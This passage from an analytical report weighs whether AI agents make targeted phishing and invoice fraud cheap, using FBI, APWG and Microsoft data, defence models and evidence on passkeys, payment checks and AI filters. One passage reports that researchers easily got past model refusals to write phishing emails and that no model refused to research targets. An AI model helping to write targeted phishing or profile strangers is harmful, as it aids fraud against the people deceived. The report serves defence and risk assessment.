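Fortra's customers may not be typical, though, and one gang can move the figures a lot. Attempts rose by another 88% in the second quarter of 2026, and APWG attributes much of that to a group called Scripted Sparrow, based in Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. The gang sends fake invoices for executive coaching, with a forged email exchange between the coaching firm and an executive at the victim's company. The same story suits almost any company, so the gang needs little more than the right names. It also controls a vast network of mule accounts, mostly at US banks.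 APWG doesn't mention any use of AI. Because the gang has both an easy way to tailor messages and plenty of accounts to receive the money, its growth doesn't show whether such gangs had been limited by the work of tailoring or by a shortage of accounts.

The average loss per complaint of business email compromise fell from about $137,000 in 2023 to $129,000 in 2024 and $123,000 in 2025. The mass-attack view predicts a fall, but 10% in two years is small compared with the fall that the cost model implies in the smallest worthwhile payoff. The amounts fraudsters ask for vary far more from quarter to quarter. Fortra's average was $83,099 in the second quarter of 2025, $48,115 in the third, $42,663 in the first quarter of 2026 and $61,732 in the second.

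Losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud fit the mass-attack view better. FBI figures show that complaints rose 48% in 2025 while losses rose 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%, to roughly $117,000. These frauds usually begin with a text, an advertisement or a dating app rather than an email. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues also make them the best-documented case of scammers using AI for conversation. More victims and smaller average losses would be expected if AI let scammers talk to more people, but people with smaller losses may also have become more willing to report them.

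This was the largest source of reported losses in 2025, at $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes it mainly to Southeast Asian operations that still relied on forced labour.

### What the FBI's AI label means

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. It labels a complaint as AI-related if the complaint mentions AI, and it doesn't have to establish that the criminal used AI, or for what. The FBI did not record this label in 2023 or 2024, so the figure can't show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing.

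| Type of crime | Complaints with the AI label | Share of complaints of that type | Share of losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Phishing | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All internet crime | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses that the FBI labels as AI-related. Under the FBI's definition, a case in which someone lost their savings to a fake AI trading program could get this label even if a person wrote every message. The label also misses cases, because the victim of a well-written phishing email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it.

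The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. Its entries add up to 13,496 complaints, leaving 8,868 unaccounted for. Even if all of those were phishing, only 5% of phishing complaints would have the label.

The FBI compares the $632 million of AI-related investment losses with the total of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would be just as large if AI had played no part in most of the other cases.

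### How much malicious email a machine writes

Researchers can estimate AI use from the text of the emails instead of relying on victims. In a 2025 study, researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that in April 2025, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages.

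Nobody can know for certain from looking at a real email that a machine wrote it, so the researchers assumed that people had written practically all email before ChatGPT's release. They measured each detector's false-alarm rate as the share of those older emails it attributed to a machine. They also had language models write emails and tested how many the detectors caught. All three detectors found a steady rise in machine-written email, and the published figures come from the most precise one.

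The two error rates matter because

share flagged = (true share × catch rate) + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 14% of all emails, machines wrote about 16.5% of them. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human emails instead, the true share would be 12%. A detector that rarely flags human text but misses some machine-written text therefore gives a minimum for the true share, which is why the researchers write "at least".

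This method becomes less reliable over time because its false-alarm rate comes from emails written in 2022, and people's writing may have changed since then, for example because they have picked up phrases from chatbots. The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda detected, so it excludes any tailored emails good enough to get past the company's filters.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) doesn't show that half of spam is targeted, because a model can reword a generic email without knowing anything about the recipients. The study gives examples of spam that look like reworded versions of each other, and suggests that attackers test which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks. A human draft that a model only polished may also count as machine-written. The study's lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI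 to remove typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies".

The lower figure for business email compromise supports that reading. If criminals had valued AI mainly for tailoring, they should have used it most in the frauds where tailoring is most profitable. Instead, AI's share of business email compromise in April 2025 was about a quarter of its share of spam, but the tools have improved greatly since then. Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that cheap voice cloning could make impersonation much more effective once attackers adopted it widely.

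The detector can also miss AI where it would matter most. An attacker might have an agent do the reconnaissance and then write the email themselves, so the text would be human-written even though AI had done most of the work.

### How many messages are tailored

No public source counts tailored messages year by year. The closest measurement in real email comes from Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, who had several language models classify 6,000 phishing emails from APWG's collection. The models labelled 65.6% as spear phishing, and their labels matched those of two human reviewers on 198 of 200 test emails.

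That share is surprisingly high for a supposedly rare attack, and the label seems broader than the usual meaning of targeted phishing. The same emails scored only 8.6% for personalisation, while emails that models wrote from Instagram posts scored 75% to 92%. Most of the real emails apparently had a specific pretext but few facts about the recipient. Some of the sample dates from 2023 or later and may include AI-written text, but the published figures don't compare earlier years with later ones.

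Individual cases show that attackers do tailor messages on a large scale. In 2024, Fortra's John Wilson described extortionists who had switched from generic threats to ones customised for each victim. APWG (2024) reported that such messages included victims' home addresses and photographs of their homes. The recipients were ordinary people, as the mass-attack view predicts, but adding these details to a standard threat requires only a database and a simple program, not an AI agent. Extortion complaints to the FBI rose by 79% in 2024 and by 3% in 2025, but many of them involve sexual blackmail, so the figures don't show that customised emails caused the rise.

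A more recent case looks more like the work of an AI agent. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an attacker who contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company. The attacker sent each one a differently worded question about a different property, from a different account, and ended each conversation with an invitation to a video meeting. One invitation came 13 minutes after an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m.

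Proofpoint sells email security, and its argument that the campaign used AI rests on how quickly a model could have done the work. A person in another time zone could also have written 30 short enquiries in an afternoon. Still, the campaign shows that some targets require little reconnaissance. Estate agents publish their listings and expect messages from strangers, so an attacker can tailor an email to them without researching their private lives.

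### Who the victims are

The FBI's examples of business email compromise include individuals as well as companies, but these individuals were about to make very large payments. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received false instructions for a transfer of more than $1.3 million. In August, home buyers sent over $449,000 after an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. A person doesn't have to be rich or powerful to be a valuable target just before a large payment, which fits Herley's idea that attackers look for concentrated and visible value.

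The Missouri case also illustrates how scarce receiving accounts can be. The following month, a city government in Oregon reported a fraudulent transfer of over $6 million, and the FBI found that the money had gone to the same account. The account holder was the victim of another scam and had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

Losses have also become more concentrated among older people, who tend to have more savings. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than in 2024. Their average loss was $38,500, compared with $20,699 across all complaints. This would be surprising if criminals were mainly moving towards people with little to steal, though the figures cover every kind of internet crime.

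Language provides some evidence for the mass-attack view. Fraudsters used to need a translator to write convincingly in a language they didn't speak, and now they can use a model. In November 2025 the FBI warned of criminals who targeted Chinese speakers in the US by posing as health insurers and Chinese police. In the second quarter of 2026, 9% of the email scams against businesses that Fortra observed were French-language attempts to get renters to pay their rent through a Canadian payment service. Renters are ordinary targets who pay small sums, and a fraudster can send the same French email to every renter in Quebec. These campaigns therefore show that attackers reach other language groups, but not that they tailor messages to individuals. Neither source gives earlier figures for comparison. The study with Barracuda can't provide that comparison either, because most of its recipients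 were in countries where English is widely spoken.

Predictions about attacks on small firms are easier to find than measurements. Koch cites the insurer Allianz as saying that smaller firms are increasingly targeted. The FBI doesn't break down its business email compromise figures by company size, so they can't confirm this.

Attackers impersonate many small organisations. APWG identified 941 impersonated brands in the second quarter of 2026, half of which appeared in five attacks or fewer. One of its members reported that many of the organisations were new to the list, particularly telecom companies. Cheaper preparation might explain this, since a fake page for a regional provider reaches few potential victims. But the monthly number of brands ranged from 467 to 552, hardly more than the 477 to 508 in the third quarter of 2023.

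### The warnings of autumn 2026

The AI-assisted attacks that government agencies urgently warned about in late 2026 were mostly not phishing. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure that had been under way since at least October. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the attackers used software that splits a goal into steps, runs hacking tools and chooses the next move. People still selected the targets and supervised the attacks.

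The FBI did not say how many incidents there were. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported "numerous" incidents without separating attempts from successful break-ins, and said the tools sped up familiar attacks rather than creating new kinds. In one October campaign, a group based in China targeted more than 200 organisations and installed malware at nine. Many attempts with a success rate under 5% is roughly what one would expect when attacks are cheap, but the targets included foreign ministries, which have long been targets of espionage.

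Koch reports a similarly broad forecast from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers it almost certain that AI will increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats through 2027. The forecast covers intrusions in general. Koch also cites Verizon's 2025 breach report, in which attacks through software flaws rose by 34% and stolen logins were the other leading way in. Phishing is one source of stolen logins, so some of its effect may be counted in that category.

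India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, described attacks more directly related to fraud. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that intruders altered business records or approval arrangements, and the victims' own payment systems then sent the money. Another Indian agency traced such break-ins to unpatched software and badly configured servers. In one campaign, AI tools cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours. CERT-In did not disclose how much money the attackers took or how they moved it.

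An attacker who can change a supplier's bank details inside a company's own systems can divert payments, as in business email compromise, without having to deceive an accounts clerk with a convincing email. If AI makes these break-ins cheaper too, some criminals may switch to them from phishing, and phishing counts could stay flat even if tailored emails cost almost nothing.

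## Which defences matter most if targeting becomes cheap

If AI agents let attackers make ten times as many attempts, defenders may not need ten times as much protection. Lohn (2026) argues in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that a few extra layers of defence can absorb a huge increase in attacks. He models a target with several defences, all of which an attack must get through. In phishing, these might be an email filter, a cautious recipient and a login check.

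If attackers make N attempts against n layers, each of which fails with probability p, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

Suppose an attack must get through three layers of defence, and each independently fails one time in ten. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one breach. With 10,000 attempts, a breach is almost certain. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality brings the chance back to 63%, so one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts.

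### When layers fail together

This result depends on the layers failing independently. In phishing, the filter and the recipient judge the same message, so an email good enough to get past one is more likely to get past the other.

Suppose each layer still fails 10% of the time on average, but fails 55% of the time against the best tenth of attempts and 5% of the time against the rest. About 17 attempts in 1,000 then get through three layers, compared with one if all attempts were equally hard to stop. A fourth layer cuts the 17 only to about nine, and the defender needs roughly four extra layers to offset a tenfold increase in attempts. Lohn calls it conservative to give every layer the same failure rate. That is right when some layers are stronger than others, but it doesn't account for attempts that are hard for every layer to stop.

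Better targeting could also make each layer fail more often. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000 and each layer's failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, the defender needs six layers to bring the chance of a breach below the original 63%.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Such an attacker has to beat each layer only once, so the average number of failed attempts before getting through is only n(1 − p) ÷ p. For the three layers in the first example, that is 27 attempts, and a fourth layer raises it to 36. The defender's best hope is then to notice the attacker in time. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker has a 25% chance of getting through three layers unnoticed and a 16% chance with four. Doubling the detection rate or halving each layer's failure rate helps more than adding a layer, since the first cuts the chance for three layers to 6% and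 the second cuts it to 5%.

In Lohn's example, a defender facing 100,000 attackers who learn needs 15 layers of defence to keep the chance of a breach below 5%. Hardly any company has 15 independent checks between an inbox and a bank transfer. The most valuable layers against phishing are therefore those that work equally well however convincing the message is.

### How much a defence has to cut

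With a payoff of $136, a click rate of 10% per email sent and the middle conversion rate, an automated email brings in about 32 cents and costs four cents. To make it unprofitable, defenders have to cut the revenue by about seven-eighths or make the email eight times as expensive.

For large frauds, even that would not be enough. If the same rates applied to a payment of $123,000, the average loss in business email compromise complaints, each email would bring in $289. A defence that stopped 99% of these frauds would prevent nearly all the losses, but the attacker would still have reason to continue, because each email would bring in almost $3 and cost four cents.

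If targeting becomes cheap, slightly reducing clicks or slightly raising costs does little to deter attackers. The defences with the most potential are those that stop nearly all clicks or replies from earning attackers money.

### Login checks against bulk and targeted attacks

Google has published unusually good data on what happens after an attacker steals a password. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examines the extra checks that Google requires when a login looks suspicious. Its data from early 2018 cover 300,000 checks faced by bots, 50,867 by phishers, and 453 by attackers targeting 214 particular accounts.

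| Extra check | Bots stopped | Bulk phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |
| State the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approve a prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Use a security key | 100% | 100% | Both of two cases |

Text-message codes failed against 4% of bulk phishing attacks and 24% of targeted attacks, while phone prompts failed against 1% and 10%. This is direct evidence that targeting weakens a defence, though the 10% figure has a margin of error of nine percentage points either way. Doerfler and colleagues think targeted attackers did better because they had more sophisticated tools and spent more time on each victim. AI agents could give ordinary criminals both advantages.

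In the campaign that earns 32 cents per email, text-message codes that stop 76% of thefts would leave the attacker nearly eight cents, still about twice the cost of each email. Phone prompts that stop 90% would leave just over three cents, slightly less than the cost. But these rates are for a single check, and a determined attacker tries again. If three attempts on the same account were independent, the attacker would have a 56% chance of getting past text-message codes at least once and a 27% chance of getting past phone prompts.

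*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), a research summary from Google, reports that hackers for hire charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for more than a month. It estimates that one user in a million faced this level of risk. If agents can do much of this work for a few dollars, many more people could face that risk.

The figures for bulk phishing are probably out of date. Since 2018, phishing-as-a-service platforms such as Tycoon2FA have made it routine for attackers to pass a victim's code to the real site while it is still valid. The results for targeted attacks may now be a better guide to how well text-message codes work against ordinary phishing.

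### Why passkeys are different, and how attackers avoid them

A passkey or security key holds a secret that never leaves the device. At login, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it, but only for the website where the owner registered the key. Even a deceived victim on a fake site has no code to give away. This is called phishing-resistant authentication, and its failure rate should hardly depend on how convincing the lure is.

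Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, tested two attacks on passkeys. One needs a corrupted device for storing the keys, and the other needs changes to the victim's browser. They conclude that successful attacks take substantial effort and resources, and that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds. Both attacks require much more than a convincing email.

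Google's evidence for security keys comes from very few cases, but it supports the same conclusion. Thomas and Moscicki report that no user who relied *exclusively* on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation. If an account also accepts a text-message code when the owner loses the key, an attacker can try to steal the code instead.

Attackers can also get around passkeys with device-code phishing, the method that EvilTokens customers used. The victim logs in on the real site, so the passkey doesn't block the login, but in doing so the victim approves the attacker's access. A company can switch off device-code sign-in for employees who don't need it.

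Attackers can also get around login protections by stealing the token, a small file that keeps a user logged in after login. According to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), attackers bypassed multifactor login (which requires more than a password) ten times as often by stealing tokens with malware as by using fake login pages. Passkeys protect only the login, so companies also need to protect the devices where tokens are stored.

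These details are missing from the claim, repeated in Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), that multifactor login can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. More than 97% of such attacks are simple password guessing, according to Virtualization Review. If multifactor login stopped all the guessing and only two-thirds of the other attacks, it would still block 99%. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well multifactor login stops targeted phishing.

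The main drawback of stronger login checks is that they can lock out legitimate users. In one Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when asked for it. Doerfler and colleagues found that over 97% of users who faced an extra check got into their accounts within a short time. But a company that removes all weaker alternatives needs another safe way to help people who lose their security keys.

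### Confirming payments through a second channel

Passkeys do not stop business email compromise when an employee makes the payment willingly. The equivalent defence is a rule that staff must confirm a request by another route before they pay a new account or change a payee's bank details. For a supplier, that could mean calling a phone number already on file. This works however convincing the email is, because the real supplier will say that the account isn't theirs.

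There seems to be no published trial of such checks, so the case for them rests on how they work and how little they cost. If a company handles 100 changes of bank details a year and each check takes 15 minutes at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the checks cost $864 a year. They would break even by preventing one loss of $123,000 every 142 years. If they caught half of all frauds, they would break even for a company that would otherwise lose that much once every 71 years.

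Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a campaign that illustrates why the check belongs at the point of payment. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a script to reach more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Some of the messages appeared to come from the chief executive and asked the company to pay a salary into a different account. Others asked for a list of customers' unpaid invoices, which could help a fraudster bill those customers. The emails had no links or attachments for a filter to scan, and they didn't send anyone to a fake login page, where a passkey would have helped.

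The attacker needed hardly any reconnaissance because the messages went to shared mailboxes, such as those of payroll departments. Each organisation received fewer than two messages on average, so a warning from one employee would have protected few colleagues. A payroll clerk could have stopped the fraud by asking the executive in person, whether a human, a script or an AI agent wrote the email.

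Microsoft also found that 87% to 92% of opening messages in business email compromise during the quarter were generic attempts to start a conversation, while only 3% to 8% asked for a specific transaction or document. A filter that looks for suspicious payment requests would therefore miss most first messages. A payment check works regardless of how long the conversation lasts or who conducts it.

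The employee has to make the confirming call, because attackers use the phone too. By the end of June 2026, malicious calls on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling service, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. An incoming call from someone who sounds like the supplier is not confirmation, particularly now that voice cloning is cheap. The check can still fail if the attacker controls the supplier's phone line or if an employee skips it under pressure.

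Companies and banks can also delay payments to new accounts. Lohn models defences that delay an attack, assuming the chance of someone noticing it stays constant over time. If detection takes a day on average, a one-day delay lets 37% of frauds through unnoticed and a three-day delay lets 5% through. Real invoice fraud may take much longer to discover, because the genuine supplier might not ask about a missing payment for weeks. A delay therefore works best when someone checks the payment in the meantime.

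### What AI email filters can do

Filters reduce the share of phishing emails that reach an inbox, which cuts the attacker's revenue as much as an equal percentage drop in the click rate would. Heiding and colleagues tested whether language models could improve filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones.

The test included the 51 AI-written emails from the experiment with volunteers. The volunteers' email providers had not blocked any of these, although nobody had exempted them from filtering. Claude flagged all 51, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. This suggests that a well-chosen model could catch targeted emails that ordinary filters miss, but a different model could miss most of them. All ten of the emails Claude missed were ordinary phishing emails.

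Claude often pointed to the sender's address as a reason for suspicion. The researchers had sent their emails from newly bought domains, so the model might be worse at detecting phishing sent from a colleague's hijacked account.

The test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. Even if the true rate were 15%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. Small differences in this rate matter because most email is legitimate. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 emails are phishing. A filter with the tested detection rate would stop about 970 of them, but with a 1% false alarm rate it would also stop 990 legitimate emails, about half of all the emails it stopped.

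Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 to $8.94, using prices for newer models than the ones they tested. At those prices, UC San Diego Health, whose email gateway lets through about 15 million messages a month, would pay about $50,000 to $134,000 a month to screen them all. Screening only unusual messages, such as first contacts from unknown senders, would cost far less.

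They also estimate that at the lowest conversion rate, screening with Claude Opus is worthwhile if at least 1.12% of emails are phishing, compared with an actual share of about 1%. But their published inputs give that threshold only if every phishing email gets a click. At a 10% click rate, the threshold would be about 11%. At the middle conversion rate, with phishing making up 1% of emails, screening everything would pay only if each successful attack cost the victim more than about $390. Screening everything therefore makes sense for a company that could lose $123,000, but not for a victim who would lose $136.

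Czybik and colleagues' experiment probably doesn't show how well filters detect targeted phishing. They report that the university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, and conclude that phishing is hard to detect from its language. But the university had whitelisted their sending server so that the filter would not interfere with the experiment, and the emails probably came from that server. Czybik and colleagues also note that the invented senders' names would have revealed the campaign. If an attacker reuses names or domains, defenders can look for that pattern even when every email is different.

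### Training, public information and model safeguards

Training staff and publishing less information are both meant to reduce clicks. At UC San Diego Health, training cut the click rate by about an eighth. A cut that size would lower the attacker's revenue from 32 cents per email to 28. Czybik and colleagues still recommend teaching staff about personalised phishing, but they consider technical controls the most reliable protection. Training time may be better spent practising payment checks, since an employee who follows them doesn't have to recognise the fraud.

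Heiding and colleagues suggest that people remove public information that is useful to attackers but not to themselves. If a search for someone's address turned up nothing, the attacker would have to send a generic email. Judging by the German click rates, that could prevent about two-fifths of clicks. Trimming a long profile to a short one may not help, because people with short profiles clicked on tailored emails most often. Universities and public bodies also have to publish names and roles. The payroll campaign in June hardly used personal information.

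Safeguards in AI models have little effect on the cost of phishing. Most of the models that Heiding and colleagues tried refused open requests for a phishing email, but the researchers got around the refusals easily, and no model refused to research a target. A good phishing email can have the same text as an honest one, so stricter refusals would also block legitimate work. The German system ran on freely available models, outside any provider's control, for three cents an email.

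Safeguards might still reduce the quality of attacks by pushing criminals from the best models to weaker ones, which may make more mistakes about the recipient. AI companies can also look for suspicious patterns across an account, such as a customer who researches thousands of strangers and writes to each one. This should work better than judging emails one at a time, but only for models that run on the company's own servers.

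### Shutting down domains, kits and mule accounts

Shutting down the domains that attackers send from raises their costs only slightly, because domains add only about a cent per email. If defenders shut down domains five times as fast, the attacker would pay four cents more per email and still make a profit in the 32-cent example. The speed of takedowns matters more than the cost they add, because a campaign that finishes in three hours is over before most takedowns begin.

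Action against rented phishing platforms looks more promising. Microsoft led an operation against one such platform, Tycoon2FA, in early March 2026. Monthly phishing messages linked to it fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026, and no rival replaced it at a similar scale.

The operation probably caused less of the decline than that figure suggests. Microsoft's reported monthly changes imply that the volume had already fallen to about 8.7 million in February, before the takedown. It fell 86% from there to June. The steepest fall came in May, two months after the operation, and Microsoft's first-quarter report had described a partial recovery. Tycoon2FA also accounted for well under 1% of the roughly 2.5 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected each month. Some customers may have moved to device-code phishing or phone calls, both of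 which grew in 2026.

Taking down a platform that rents out phishing kits raises an attacker's fixed cost, because a criminal who builds a system needs more than ten times as many targets to break even as one who rents a kit. Losing access to rented kits could therefore put small gangs out of business, at least until coding agents make replacements cheap to build.

If a shortage of money mules limits what a gang can collect, closing half of its mule accounts halves its income, however many people it deceives. Doerfler and colleagues found some evidence that stolen passwords are plentiful and hard to use. They studied 400,000 Google accounts whose valid passwords phishers had stolen, and only 20.4% had any new sign-in activity over roughly three months. Some phishers may have been waiting to use the passwords, or may have wanted them for another service.

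There is little direct evidence on how much fraud such closures prevent. Gangs can recruit new mules or switch to cryptocurrency, and Scripted Sparrow, the gang behind the fake coaching invoices, had a vast network of accounts. Banks also have to act quickly, because a mule may forward the money within hours.

### Priorities under both views

This section ranks defences by how much of the attacker's revenue they could remove, how little their effect depends on the quality of the phishing message, and how good the evidence for them is. The order of the lower entries is uncertain.

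| Defence | What it mainly cuts | If targeting becomes a mass attack | If cash-out remains the main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment checks through a second channel | Conversion in invoice and payroll fraud | Small firms need them as much as large ones | Still essential, because large payments remain the best targets |
| 2. Phishing-resistant authentication | Conversion in password theft | Everyone needs it | People with access to money or many accounts need it first |
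| 3. Closing mule accounts and delaying payments | Conversion at cash-out | Useful, unless criminals find other ways to move money | The most direct way to limit total fraud |
| 4. AI email filtering | Delivery | More valuable as volume grows | Useful for companies, but less urgent |
| 5. Action against phishing platforms | Fixed cost advantage of renting | Short-lived if agents can rebuild the tools | Useful while few criminals can build their own |
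| 6. Safeguards in AI models | Quality of targeting | Useful against criminals who need the best models | Little effect |
| 7. Training and less public information | Click rate | A small reduction | A small reduction |

The first two priorities are the same under both views because these defences work no matter how many emails arrive or how well an agent writes them. Payment checks come first because they protect the largest sums and a company can introduce them almost immediately. Microsoft (2026), which sells login software, ranks phishing-resistant login and passkeys among the best safeguards against cyberattacks.

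The two views differ mainly on how quickly to protect people who have never seemed worth targeting. A company that accepts the sceptics' case can start with passkeys for people who approve payments or administer email accounts. If the mass-attack view is right, the company should extend them to everyone else soon afterwards. Ordinary employees and customers have good reason to use passkeys either way, because passkeys also protect against password guessing, which doesn't require a lure.
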